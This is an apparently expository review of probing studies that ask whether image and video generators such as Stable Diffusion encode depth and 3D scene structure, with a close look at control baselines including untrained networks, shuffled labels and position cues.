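DINOv2 led on every measure. Its developers had used several benchmark datasets, including NYUv2, to select its training images, which may have helped it on the indoor scenes. El Banani and colleagues call Stable Diffusion a close second. That fits the results for indoor surface normals, but on depth both DeiT III, which learned only to classify photographs, and iBOT did better. The results support their conclusion that the ability to represent depth is not unique to generators.

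The worst results in the table count against the idea that depth can be decoded from any good image model. The probe on the CLIP transformer misjudged depth in rooms by almost a metre, and El Banani and colleagues think it captured little more than rough expectations such as "floor pixels are close". A larger CLIP transformer did no better. Training images do not explain this, because a CLIP transformer trained on LAION, as Stable Diffusion was, still had an error of 0.935 metres, about twice Stable Diffusion's. Replacing the transformer with a convolutional network and training on more varied crops lowered the error to 0.478 metres, about the same as Stable Diffusion's. El Banani and colleagues looked for a single cause of caption-trained networks' poor scores but did not find one.

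A probing score does not rank networks by how much depth estimation they do, even when the labels are good. MiDaS is built to output depth, and Chen and colleagues took their labels from it, yet the probe recovered indoor depth less accurately from its activations than from a classifier's. One likely reason is that MiDaS learned depth only up to scale and shift, while this test required depth in metres. On single objects, where the rescaling removes that disadvantage, MiDaS beats Stable Diffusion but still trails DINOv2 and DeiT III.

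### Matching points across two views

A network that represents a scene in three dimensions should have similar activations for the same point on an object seen from different sides. El Banani and colleagues tested this without training a probe. They matched each point in one photograph of an object with the point in a second photograph that had the most similar activations, then counted the matches that were close to correct in 3D.

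Activations from the second stage of Stable Diffusion's decoder gave 91 per cent correct matches when the viewpoint changed by less than 30 degrees, but 11 per cent when it changed by 90 to 120 degrees. DINOv2's last layer fell from 91 to 32 per cent over the same range. No network did well on large changes. Stable Diffusion made systematic errors on photographs of chairs. It matched a leg with another leg, or a seat corner with the wrong seat corner, as if the activations encoded the kind of part together with its place in the frame.

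El Banani and colleagues, who set out to measure 3D awareness, raise the comparison version of the objection. They suggest that these networks may simply be good "image models", and that features that distinguish images well are enough to recover the visible surface.

### Video generators and two control groups

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, probed networks trained on video. They warn that a probe might estimate some 3D properties from the raw video by itself, which would make a network's score weak evidence that the network encodes those properties. They therefore added two controls. The lower one is DINOv2, which processed each frame separately, so any agreement between frames had to come from the probe. The upper one is Fast3R, which was trained to predict 3D points directly from several images.

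Their probe is a shallow transformer that receives activations for four frames of a video. It predicts a depth map for each frame, the camera's position, and a point map, which gives the 3D location of every visible pixel in the coordinates of the first frame. Predicting the point map requires global structure, because the four frames have to fit into one scene. The labels came from VGGT, an existing reconstruction network, which received all the frames. The videos came from CO3Dv2, where the camera circles a single object, and DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes.

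| Network | Objects: depth error | Objects: point error | Scenes: depth error | Scenes: point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frame by frame (lower control) | 0.209 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 2.814 |
| V-JEPA (video encoder) | 0.214 | 0.439 | 0.613 | 1.576 |
| CogVideoX (generator) | 0.231 | 0.485 | 0.608 | 1.748 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (generator) | 0.196 | 0.391 | 0.445 | 1.306 |
| WAN2.1-14B (generator) | 0.151 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 1.051 |
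| Fast3R (upper control) | 0.145 | 0.262 | 0.514 | 1.379 |

On videos of objects, WAN2.1-14B, the best generator, had a 28 per cent lower depth error than DINOv2 applied frame by frame, and a 49 per cent lower point error. On videos of scenes, the gaps were 40 and 63 per cent. DINOv2, an image encoder, beat V-JEPA and CogVideoX on depth in both sets of videos, but its point error was the worst in the table. Depth separates these networks less than global structure does, so it is a weak test of whether a network models a scene. On scenes, which were not in Fast3R's training data, WAN2.1-14B overtook Fast3R, a 3D specialist, on both measures.

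The lower control shows what a probe can do without links between frames, but not what it can do with raw pixels, because DINOv2 is itself a highly trained network. WAN also learned from video, where nearby things shift more than distant ones when the camera moves. Stable Diffusion learned from single images, which lack this information about depth, so we can't assume it has WAN's global structure.

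Huang and colleagues tried three layers and four timesteps for each generator. The middle layers, at a low but not the lowest noise level, always gave the best results. They reason that the last layers specialise in producing the output image, and that denoising is too easy with almost no noise and impossible with too much. Halving the width of the probe raised every error but did not change the ranking of the networks. The effect of model size was mixed. The large WAN2.1 had a 23 per cent lower point error than the small one, but a larger CogVideoX did slightly worse than a smaller one.

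### Newer generators and encoders

Image generators have improved greatly since Stable Diffusion 1.4, and so have the encoders they are compared with. Encoders are usually tested with a linear depth probe on NYUv2, where the largest DINOv2 had an error of 0.372 metres. Its successor reaches 0.309 (*DINOv3*, 2025), and LingBot-Vision reaches 0.296 with a seventh of DINOv3's parameters (*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, 2026). Encoders trained with captions still do worse. These figures are not comparable with El Banani and colleagues' table, because that study used a more powerful probe.

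Most frozen-feature results for the newest generators concern video. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) trained light decoders on activations from Google's Veo 3 and the open model Wan 2.2, leaving the generators' weights unchanged, and reports strong results on depth and camera position. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) fitted the same light probe to video generators and to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The generators gave sharper depth and preserved the shape of a set of shelves, while the vision-language models gave a coarse layout with blurred edges. The vision-language models were better at naming what was in the room, and the probes on all the video generators missed the sofa.

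For still images, recent results come from generators that researchers trained further to output depth. *Edit2Perceive* (2025) did this with FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, and FLUX.1 Kontext, a version that edits existing images. On NYUv2, the average error was 5.3 per cent of the true distance for FLUX.1 and 4.4 per cent for Kontext. These are impressive depth estimators, but El Banani and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of test. Success after further training may mean that the network already represented depth, or only that its weights were a good starting point for learning it.

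A generator's score on frozen features also depends on how researchers extract them. El Banani and colleagues found that almost no noise worked best and used timestep 1, whereas *CleanDIFT* (2024) got the lowest error from a linear probe at timestep 299. The same paper introduced a way to extract diffusion features without adding noise, which gave clearly better depth. Published scores for generators are therefore best read as lower bounds, and Stable Diffusion's fifth place in the table of depth maps could be partly due to how its features were extracted.

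### What "good" means

The claim that any good image representation would pass the depth test is false if "good" means that the network trained well on a large number of images. CLIP was among the most widely used image networks when El Banani and colleagues tested it, and its transformer version did badly. An objector might answer that CLIP is not good in the relevant sense, because it is good at naming things but poor at locating them. That answer moves toward defining a good representation as one that yields depth, which would make the claim true by definition and uninformative about Stable Diffusion.

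Measuring a model's quality without reference to depth would avoid the circularity. One possible measure comes from El Banani and colleagues, although they did not propose it for this purpose. Across their networks, depth scores rose and fell with scores on matching parts between different animals or objects of the same kind, such as the left ears of two dogs. The objection could then be that networks with good local features, in this sense, also tend to yield depth. This claim is substantive and has some evidence behind it, but it describes a tendency among a few dozen networks.

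However, the objection does not require depth to be decodable from every good image model. It is enough that DINOv2 and DeiT III, which do not generate images, yield better depth maps than Stable Diffusion.

There are two possible explanations for the success of those networks. Depth may be so easy to infer from a picture that most decent features expose it, in which case finding it in a generator shows very little. Or learning images well may require learning depth, in which case the generator, the classifier and DINOv2 all model something about the scene, and the probing result is real but not special to generators. King and colleagues take the second view of video, arguing that a network cannot generate consistent footage without implicitly learning how the physical world works.

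Whether depth is decodable from every good image model depends on how much detail the probe has to recover. The claim holds up well for judging which of two regions is farther away, where even OpenCLIP scores 99.2. It holds up poorly for full depth maps, where the worst network's error was almost three times the best network's. Danier and colleagues tested 20 networks on individual depth cues and found that sensitivity to them emerged in the more recent, larger ones. Training networks further on the cues also improved their depth estimation, even though the training included no depth maps. Networks therefore acquire some depth information as they get better at images.

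Chen and colleagues' experiment falls between these two cases. They predicted a full depth map, but for pictures with an obvious subject, and their score left a good part of the variation unexplained. None of the comparisons here used their 617 pictures. Fitting their linear probe to DINOv2 and DeiT III on those pictures would be a small experiment, and it would show directly whether depth is easier to decode from the generator's activations.

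The second reading also has limits. Reconstructing photographs from a quarter of their patches is surely a way of learning images, yet MAE, which was trained to do this, gave poor depth maps. Ding could still read the viewing direction of simple rendered scenes from all eight networks he tested, including MAE. Matching between views breaks down when the camera moves far, so the better networks seem to learn about the surface visible from one viewpoint. El Banani and colleagues describe the representations as "view-consistent, not 3D consistent", which is less than most people mean by a model of a three-dimensional scene.

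## Untrained networks and shuffled labels as controls

Every network in those comparisons was trained on many images, so the scores do not show how much of a probe's success depends on that training. Some of it may come from the network's input, its architecture, or the probe's own fitted weights. To estimate how much, researchers fit the same probe to the same architecture with random weights and measure how far the score falls. Chen and colleagues ran this control, and the first step of the argument for a scene model depends on it.

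### How a random network can pass

A probe can do much better than guessing even on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio attached probes to every stage of a small, untrained network for MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the images passed through the random layers, whereas guessing among the ten digits would give an error of 90 per cent.

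Probes can work on untrained networks partly because random layers keep most of the information they receive. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and a random matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs almost never maps two different inputs to the same output. Stable Diffusion's U-Net easily meets this condition because it expands the latent's 4 numbers per cell to 320.

Random layers can also make information easier to read. Many networks follow the multiplication with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and Alain and Bengio saw the biggest improvement at the first ReLU. Suppose the input is a single number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the label is $|x|$. A linear probe on $x$ can do no better than a constant guess. But $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$ is exactly $|x|$, so a linear probe on those two numbers makes no errors. A random layer will contain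 hundreds of similar functions that bend in different places, and some weighted sum of them comes close to $|x|$.

An untrained network can make information easier for a linear probe to read, so a good probing score is not by itself evidence of training. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained network's removes what the input, the architecture and the size of the probe contribute without training. The difference is only a rough estimate of the effect of training, because random layers can destroy information as well as expose it.

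### The untrained copy of Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues fitted probes to a randomised copy of Stable Diffusion at the last of the 15 denoising steps. For layout, the copy's best layer reached a Dice score of 0.30, while the trained decoder's layers averaged 0.85. Comparing a best layer with an average if anything understates the gap. The copy's lowest depth error was 0.95, against 0.47 for the trained network.

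A probe that has learned nothing can get different Dice scores depending on how it guesses. Marking every pixel as object scores 0.30 if the object fills about 18 per cent of the frame, while marking every pixel as background, the safest guess when the object is small, scores 0. The untrained network's 0.30 is within the range that a probe can reach without learning anything.

For depth, a probe that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1 if Chen and colleagues scaled the MiDaS maps to a standard deviation of one. They do not report this scaling, but two of their other results are consistent with it. A probe on the autoencoder, reading a latent that was still mostly noise, had an error of 0.96, almost the same as the untrained network's 0.95. Since both sources were nearly uninformative and gave almost the same error, that error is probably close to what a probe would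 get by always predicting the average. For their interventions, they also compared each depth map with a copy shifted by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, and the median error was 1.02. With a standard deviation of one, that implies a correlation of about 0.48 between a map and its shifted copy, which is plausible for a shift of about a fifth of the frame.

The clues are consistent and imply that the probes on the untrained network did only slightly better than a constant guess, though they don't prove the scaling.

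The random network scored so close to zero that it may have been too easy a control to beat. Chen and colleagues do not say what input it received. If they gave it the latents from the trained network's run, then at step 15 its input was an almost finished picture, and the probe still could read almost no depth from its activations. But if the random network had to generate its own latents, its noise estimates were meaningless, and the latent at step 15 never contained the picture that MiDaS had labelled. In that case the low scores are weak evidence about random layers, because any network would fail without the picture.

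The choice of layer matters too. Chen and colleagues probed the self-attention layers. With random weights, such a layer probably gives each cell close to an even average of the grid, so all cells end up with nearly the same numbers. This would blur away the position of everything in the picture. The U-Net also carries the picture past the layer along a direct connection, so a probe placed after the two paths join might have scored better on the untrained network.

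A probe on an untrained network can score lower than a probe on the network's input, so beating the untrained network does not imply beating the input. For example, in Chen and colleagues' results, a probe on an autoencoder layer that processed the finished latent reached a Dice of 0.71, more than twice the untrained U-Net's score.

They report the control only for the last step, although their most surprising claim is about the first five steps. This gap matters less if the random network received the trained network's latents, because the last step would then have given it the cleanest input and its best chance of scoring well.

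### Testing against many random networks

Chen and colleagues used one randomised network, and one comparison cannot show how much such scores vary by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, proposes a formal test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

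The equivalent for a neural network is an analysis that finds an explanation in a network with random weights. To guard against this, the test runs the whole analysis on $B$ random networks as well as on the trained one. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the trained network's score and $T^{(b)}$ the score of random network number $b$. The p-value, which estimates how often a random network would do at least as well, is

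$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

The symbol # is the number of random networks that match or beat the trained one. If none of 20 random networks does, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the customary limit of 0.05. If one does, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is no longer significant. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the fraction keeps the rate of false alarms within the chosen limit for any number of random networks.

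Chen and colleagues used only one random network, so the smallest possible p-value in this test is 1/2, and their result could not have been significant whatever the scores. Nineteen more random copies would lower that minimum to 1/21, just under the 0.05 limit, and would take little compute because random networks need no training.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. In the sentiment task, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations. Every layer of the trained network did far better than chance, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising trend. In the part-of-speech task, only BERT's middle layers passed the test. The other layers also hold information about grammar, but much of it can already be read from the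 list of numbers that represents each word before the first layer.

The last task, from Gurnee and Tegmark's search for world models in language models, is the closest to the dispute about image generators. It predicts the latitude and longitude of a place from the activations for its name. The replication used a small language model, Pythia-160m, and randomised its processing layers but kept its trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each piece of text at the input. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains.

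The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, so nearly half of the variation in location was available from the names. After the random layers, $R^2$ fell to about 0.38, which shows that they scrambled some of this information. A trained layer with an $R^2$ of 0.42 would beat the random network but still be worse than the input. Pythia's trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers they were about 25 standard deviations ahead.

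That figure looks enormous for a slight improvement because it measures the gap in units of how much the random networks differ from one another, and they evidently differed very little. This is somewhat reassuring about Chen and colleagues' experiment. If random copies of Stable Diffusion are as alike as random copies of Pythia, testing more of them would hardly change the result, and a gap as large as 0.30 against 0.85 is unlikely to be luck. The doubts about the network's input and the choice of layer would remain.

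Researchers can also use milder controls, such as randomising only one block of a network or using a copy from partway through training. Each baseline tests something different, so reporting that a network "beat the random baseline" is incomplete without specifying which one.

### A generator that failed the control

The control can completely change a conclusion. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a generator that builds drug-like molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. They trained linear probes to predict eleven properties from the network's activations for 32,054 molecules. The probes did well, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 for molecular size and 0.59 for a composite drug-likeness score. Without the control, these results would suggest that the generator had learned some chemistry.

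They then built the same architecture with random weights, ran the same molecules through it and fitted the same probes. Probes on the untrained network scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. They scored 0.581 for drug-likeness, compared with 0.586 on the trained network, and slightly higher than the trained network's probes for molecular size. A S and colleagues call this negative control their most consequential result, and they do not take high probe scores as evidence that the generator had learned chemistry.

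This case closely resembles the objection to Chen and colleagues. The network that A S and colleagues probed receives a molecule's structure as input, and a standard program can use that structure to calculate every property they probed, just as MiDaS calculates the depth map from the picture. The calculations differ in difficulty, though. A molecule's weight is a sum over its atoms, and the network's activations also combine information over all atoms, so even random layers are likely to preserve something close to a count of each kind of atom. Depth in a picture depends on both what a patch shows and what surrounds it, which a sum over random features does not supply.

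This result rests on a single random initialisation, and A S and colleagues ran the control only with a random division of the molecules into training and test sets, not with the stricter division that keeps similar molecules apart. They also stress that training clearly had an effect, since the trained network can generate useful molecules and the untrained one cannot, but their probes could not detect it. A network that fails the control may therefore still have learned a great deal, including about the property in question, but its probing score is not evidence that it did.

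### Shuffled labels and control tasks

SynFlowNet passed a different control. A S and colleagues assigned the labels to molecules at random and refitted the probes, which then performed at chance level. This rules out memorised training examples and leaks between training and test data as explanations for the original probes' success. It doesn't show that the network learned the property, because the untrained network also passed the probe test.

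Memorisation was not a serious worry for Chen and colleagues' linear probes. With 1,280 weights and about 63,000 training cells, a depth probe could explain only about 2 per cent of the variation in random labels if the cells were independent. The cells are not independent, so the real figure would be higher, but Chen and colleagues scored the probes on pictures they had not used for training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a more demanding control for language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. "Cat" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by memorising which word has which tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. A probe with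 high accuracy and low selectivity could have learned nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the representation.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that represents each word with numbers that depend on its sentence. Probes with a hidden layer predicted real parts of speech very accurately, but did nearly as well on invented labels assigned at random to each distinct word. Linear probes were about as accurate on the real labels and much more selective, meaning that their accuracy dropped more on the invented ones. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but substantially less selective, so the first layer's small advantage may come from how easily probes can tell individual words apart there.

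This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to use linear probes. It raises more doubt about El Banani and colleagues' stronger nonlinear probes, although researchers can still rank networks by using the same probe on each.

A similar control for depth would give each picture the depth map of another picture. The probe could then learn only what depth maps have in common, such as the ground at the bottom of the frame being nearer than whatever is above it. Shuffling individual pixels would make the control much weaker because it would also destroy that regularity. Chen and colleagues report neither version. Swapping whole maps would have shown how much of their score comes from typical composition.

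### How much effort the probe needs

Probe accuracy can hide a difference between a trained and a random network if the probe eventually succeeds on both. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, note that probes are often not clearly more accurate on trained language models than on random ones. Earlier researchers had to restrict the probe's size or its training data to see a difference. Voita and Titov instead measure the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

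They treat probing as a problem of sending a message. A sender and a receiver both have the network's activations, and only the sender has the labels. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to do it, since labels that a probe predicts confidently cost almost nothing to send. In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block, of $t_1$ labels, goes without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on what the receiver already has and use it to encode the next block, and so on. With $S$ blocks that end at positions $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total length is

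$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, $h$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the labels.

Suppose 1,000 patches are each labelled "object" or "background". Encoding the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. With a probe, the first 100 labels still take 100 bits, but a probe trained on them might encode the next 300 at 0.5 bits each, and a probe trained on all 400 might encode the last 600 at 0.3 bits each. The total is 100 + 150 + 180 = 430 bits. In another network the probe might learn more slowly, using 0.9 and then 0.5 bits per label, for a total of 670 bits. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels might be equally accurate for both networks, but the labels were easier to learn from the first network's activations.

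Voita and Titov found that description length separates real linguistic labels from random ones, and trained networks from random ones, in cases where accuracy does not. Description length also changed less than accuracy when they varied the probe's settings.

The gap in ordinary scores between trained and untrained Stable Diffusion is already wide, so this refinement isn't needed to tell them apart. It would be more useful for comparing the generator with other trained networks, whose depth scores are often close. Chen and colleagues' training set of 246 pictures already favours representations that a probe can learn from quickly, but it gives the probe's score at only one training-set size.

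### Adapters, and what training supplies

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, made a broader case for the scene-model reading, with an untrained network as a control. They set out to recover four properties from several kinds of generator. These were depth, surface normals, albedo (the colour of a surface apart from its lighting) and shading (how the light falls on it). In place of a probe they used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to some of the network's weight matrices. For a matrix $W$ and an input $a$, the layer's output becomes

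$$o = Wa + W_u W_l\, a$$

$W$ stays fixed, and training adjusts only the two thin matrices $W_u$ and $W_l$. In Stable Diffusion, these adapters had 1.59 million weights, 0.17 per cent of the model's total. With them, the network takes a photograph and outputs a map of the property instead of an image, in a single pass.

This worked for face generators of different designs, a bedroom generator and Stable Diffusion, but not for StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Du and colleagues blame that failure on the low quality of the model's images. When they gave Stable Diffusion's U-Net random weights and trained the adapters in the same way, the results were poor, though they report this control only for surface normals.

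They also compared adapters with linear probes like those of Chen and colleagues, and with retraining all of Stable Diffusion's weights. The table gives the average error in surface direction, in degrees, on real photographs.

| Labelled training images | Linear probe | Adapters | Retraining all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| 1,000 | 28.5 | 22.2 | 25.2 |
| 4,000 | 28.5 | 20.3 | 28.0 |
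| 16,000 | 28.2 | 21.3 | 27.4 |

Du and colleagues take the adapters' lead as a sign that information about the scene is spread over the whole network, where a probe on one layer can't collect it. But with 250 images, about as many as Chen and colleagues had, adapters beat the probe by only 1.4 degrees. The lead grew to about 8 degrees at 4,000 images, while the probe hardly improved, so the adapters may have learned some of what they produce from the labels.

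The random U-Net control shows that the adapters could not learn surface normals on their own, so generative training must have supplied something essential. That might be a representation of surfaces, or it might be ordinary visual features, such as edges, textures and object parts, from which a small correction can construct normals. The control does not distinguish between these possibilities.

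Du and colleagues compared generators of different quality, which resembles using a series of partly trained controls. Adapters recovered better surface normals from later versions of Stable Diffusion 1, which make better images. The same held for three face generators, which they ranked by FID, a measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones. As the FID improved from 9.6 to 3.62 to 2.19, the error in the normals fell from 20.0 to 16.9 to 15.3 degrees, and the depth error fell too. But the shading error rose slightly, from 0.0106 to 0.0125, contrary to their summary that better generators give more accurate maps of the scene. The three generators also differ in design, so image quality is not the only thing that changed.

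The random U-Net's failure and the gap that Chen and colleagues found together weaken the presence version of the objection. If a picture's depth were easy to read from any activations that carry the picture, it should have been readable from random layers, much as the handwritten digits and the drug-likeness of molecules were. The evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests, because the randomised network may not have received the picture. A fair test of the presence version also has to include the input itself.

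Comparing a trained generator with a random network tests the effect of training in general, not of training to generate images. When Du and colleagues fitted adapters to DINOv2, which does not generate images, the average error in surface direction was 19.7 degrees, against 20.3 for Stable Diffusion. The depth errors were also nearly equal, at 0.209 and 0.205. A random network also can't show whether Stable Diffusion uses depth or surface direction when it makes a picture. Du and colleagues list this among their limitations, writing that it is "still ambiguous" how generators use the information.

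## What a probe can read from the picture itself

Probing an untrained network shows how well a probe can score without the generator's training. Part of a probe's score may also come from the picture being generated. To measure that part, researchers fit the same probe to the network's input instead of its activations. This input baseline may use the raw pixels, the latent, or only the position of each patch in the frame. Only the activations' improvement over the baseline can be credited to the network.

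MiDaS outputs relative inverse depth, and the position of a patch can be enough to recover that quantity across a whole floor.

### Reading a floor from the row number

Consider a level camera at height $h$ above flat ground, with a focal length of $f$ pixels. The line of sight through a pixel $r$ rows below the horizon drops $r/f$ metres for every metre it travels forward. It meets the ground when it has dropped by $h$, at the distance

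$$Z = \frac{f h}{r}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{Z} = \frac{r}{f h}$$

Distance is a curved function of the row, but inverse depth is a straight line. With $f$ = 500 pixels and $h$ = 1.5 metres, the product $fh$ is 750:

| Rows below the horizon | Distance (m) | Inverse depth (1/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 0.133 |
| 200 | 3.75 | 0.267 |

A linear probe that receives only the row number, with a weight of 1/750, recovers this floor exactly, without using the network or the picture.

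The same holds for any flat surface, including walls and ceilings, if the probe also receives the pixel's column, because the inverse depth of a plane is always a linear function of the two pixel coordinates. Different cameras and surfaces need different weights, so one probe can't fit every picture. The free scale and shift of MiDaS's output partly solve this problem. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they rescaled each depth map separately to the same average and spread. If they did, the camera's height, focal length and tilt would drop out for a picture filled by a floor, and one set of weights would fit all such pictures.

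The row number gives the wrong depth for the parts of an upright object that are above the floor. Suppose a person stands 7.5 metres from the camera in the example. Their feet are 100 rows below the horizon, and the probe gets the depth of the feet right. Their waist, 0.75 metres up, is only 50 rows below the horizon, so the probe places it 15 metres away. A point at the height of the camera lies on the horizon, so the probe places it infinitely far away. To get upright objects right, a predictor needs information about which pixels belong together and where the object touches the ground.

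### How much position explains in practice

Some depth estimators rely heavily on this cue. Van Dijk and de Croon studied MonoDepth, which estimates depth from single photographs taken from a car, in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019). They pasted cars into street scenes as if each had moved up to three times as far away. When they changed both the car's size and its position in the frame, the estimated distance was about right. When they changed only the position, the estimates were slightly too large and varied more, but still followed the intended distance. When they shrank the car but kept the point where it touched the road fixed, the estimate did not change.

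An image row gives a distance only if the height of the horizon is known, and the horizon moves when the camera tilts. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth corrected for tilt only partly. They located the horizon in each depth map by fitting a straight line to the road's disparity, which is proportional to inverse depth, against the image row. For each pixel the true horizon moved, the horizon in MonoDepth's output moved 0.60 pixels, or 0.71 when they imitated tilt by cropping the image.

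MonoDepth learned from a camera bolted to a car, so the row was an unusually reliable guide to depth. MiDaS learned from many kinds of camera and probably depends on the row less, though it may still use the horizon. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, searched for the smallest set of pixels from which several depth networks could reproduce their own output. On driving scenes, the selected pixels always included the region around the vanishing point, where the edges of the road converge. That region also shows the height of the horizon.

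A simple way to measure how well position alone predicts depth is to average the depth maps of all training pictures and use that average as the prediction for every new picture. *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus, 2014), which introduced one of the first neural networks for predicting depth from a single picture, includes this baseline for indoor photographs (NYU Depth) and street scenes (KITTI). The scale-free error in the table compares the logarithms of predicted and true depth after removing any overall difference in scale.

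| Measure | Average map | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor: RMSE (metres) | 1.244 | 0.907 |
| Indoor: scale-free error | 0.304 | 0.219 |
| Indoor: pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth | 41.8% | 61.1% |
| Streets: RMSE (metres) | 9.635 | 7.156 |
| Streets: scale-free error | 0.359 | 0.246 |
| Streets: pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth | 55.6% | 69.2% |

The network's RMSE was about a quarter lower than the average map's on both datasets. Although the average map contains no information about the individual picture, its scale-free error indoors (0.304) was lower than that of Make3D (0.325), an earlier system that analysed each picture. Eigen and colleagues do not report the error of a single constant depth, so their table does not show how much of the average map's performance comes from position and how much from reflecting the typical size of a room.

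The average map is a useful baseline for the indoor depth scores that El Banani and colleagues measured ten years later. DINOv2, their best network, improves most on the average map's error of 1.244 metres. Their worst, the CLIP transformer, achieves only about a third of that improvement, while Stable Diffusion achieves more than four fifths. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test images and crops, but it suggests that typical room layout doesn't account for most of Stable Diffusion's score on photographs.

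Results for a classifier are less favourable. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, fitted linear depth probes to a vision transformer trained to classify photographs, and to a copy with random weights. The average error was 0.875 metres for the trained network and about 1.07 metres for the random one. The random copy still did better than a constant guess, and Sanghavi suspects that the reason is position. A vision transformer adds a position code to each patch, and in indoor photographs the bottom of the frame is usually nearer than the top. On this reading, only the improvement over the random copy can be attributed to training. That improvement is an 18 per cent reduction in error by these figures, although Sanghavi gives 23 per cent.

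### Position inside the activations

Position could contribute to the score of Chen and colleagues' probe, even though Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives no position codes and the probe receives only a cell's activations, not its coordinates. Convolutional networks can encode position in their activations without being given it.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, and trained one small convolutional layer on their activations to output each pixel's position. For vertical position, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.816 for VGG and 0.951 for ResNet. With ResNet it was 0.978 even when the picture was entirely black. The same layer applied directly to photographs reached only 0.131. Because this input baseline is low, the network accounts for nearly all of the accuracy.

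The position information comes largely from the edges of the frame. Convolutional layers usually pad the border of their input with zeros so that the output keeps its size, and filters near the edge respond to those zeros. Later layers spread the effect inward. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG, the correlation for horizontal position fell from 0.742 to 0.381. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, consider this way of measuring position unreliable. Using their own measures, they still found position information from padding and concluded that it develops mainly through training.

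In *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies*, Loos and Linhardt (2025) passed 500 photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a little noise and an empty prompt. They then trained a linear probe to predict each cell's row and column from the activations. On new photographs, the probe was correct more than 90 per cent of the time in the lower blocks of the U-Net. Random guessing would get the row right about 6 per cent of the time on a 16 × 16 grid. The lower blocks did better partly because their grids are coarser, but they remained clearly better when Loos and Linhardt made the task equally coarse for the other blocks.

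The lower blocks include the decoder's 16 × 16 block, where Chen and colleagues found their best depth probe. A linear probe there can read the row of each cell and use it to estimate how far away the floor is, though this doesn't show that their probe did so.

An untrained network is a weaker control if networks learn to encode position during training. A random copy would then lack position information as well as depth information, so a probe that used only position would still score much better on the trained network. The gap in depth error that Chen and colleagues found between the two networks may therefore be partly due to position. Measuring that part requires a baseline that receives the position.

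### The autoencoder probe

Chen and colleagues did run one comparison that comes close to an input baseline. To find out whether the latents already contain depth, they fitted their probes to the self-attention layer of the autoencoder. At the last step, when the latent is finished, the scores were:

| Probe on | Layout: Dice (higher is better) | Depth: RMSE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.84 |
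| Generator | 0.85 | 0.47 |

At step 5, when the latent is still noisy, the autoencoder's scores were far worse.

A probe can read much of the layout from the autoencoder but misses most of the depth. If the depth maps have a standard deviation of one, as other scores suggest, the autoencoder probe explains about 29 per cent of the variation in depth and the generator's probe about 78 per cent. For layout, the autoencoder probe scores 0.71 and the generator's probe scores 0.14 higher.

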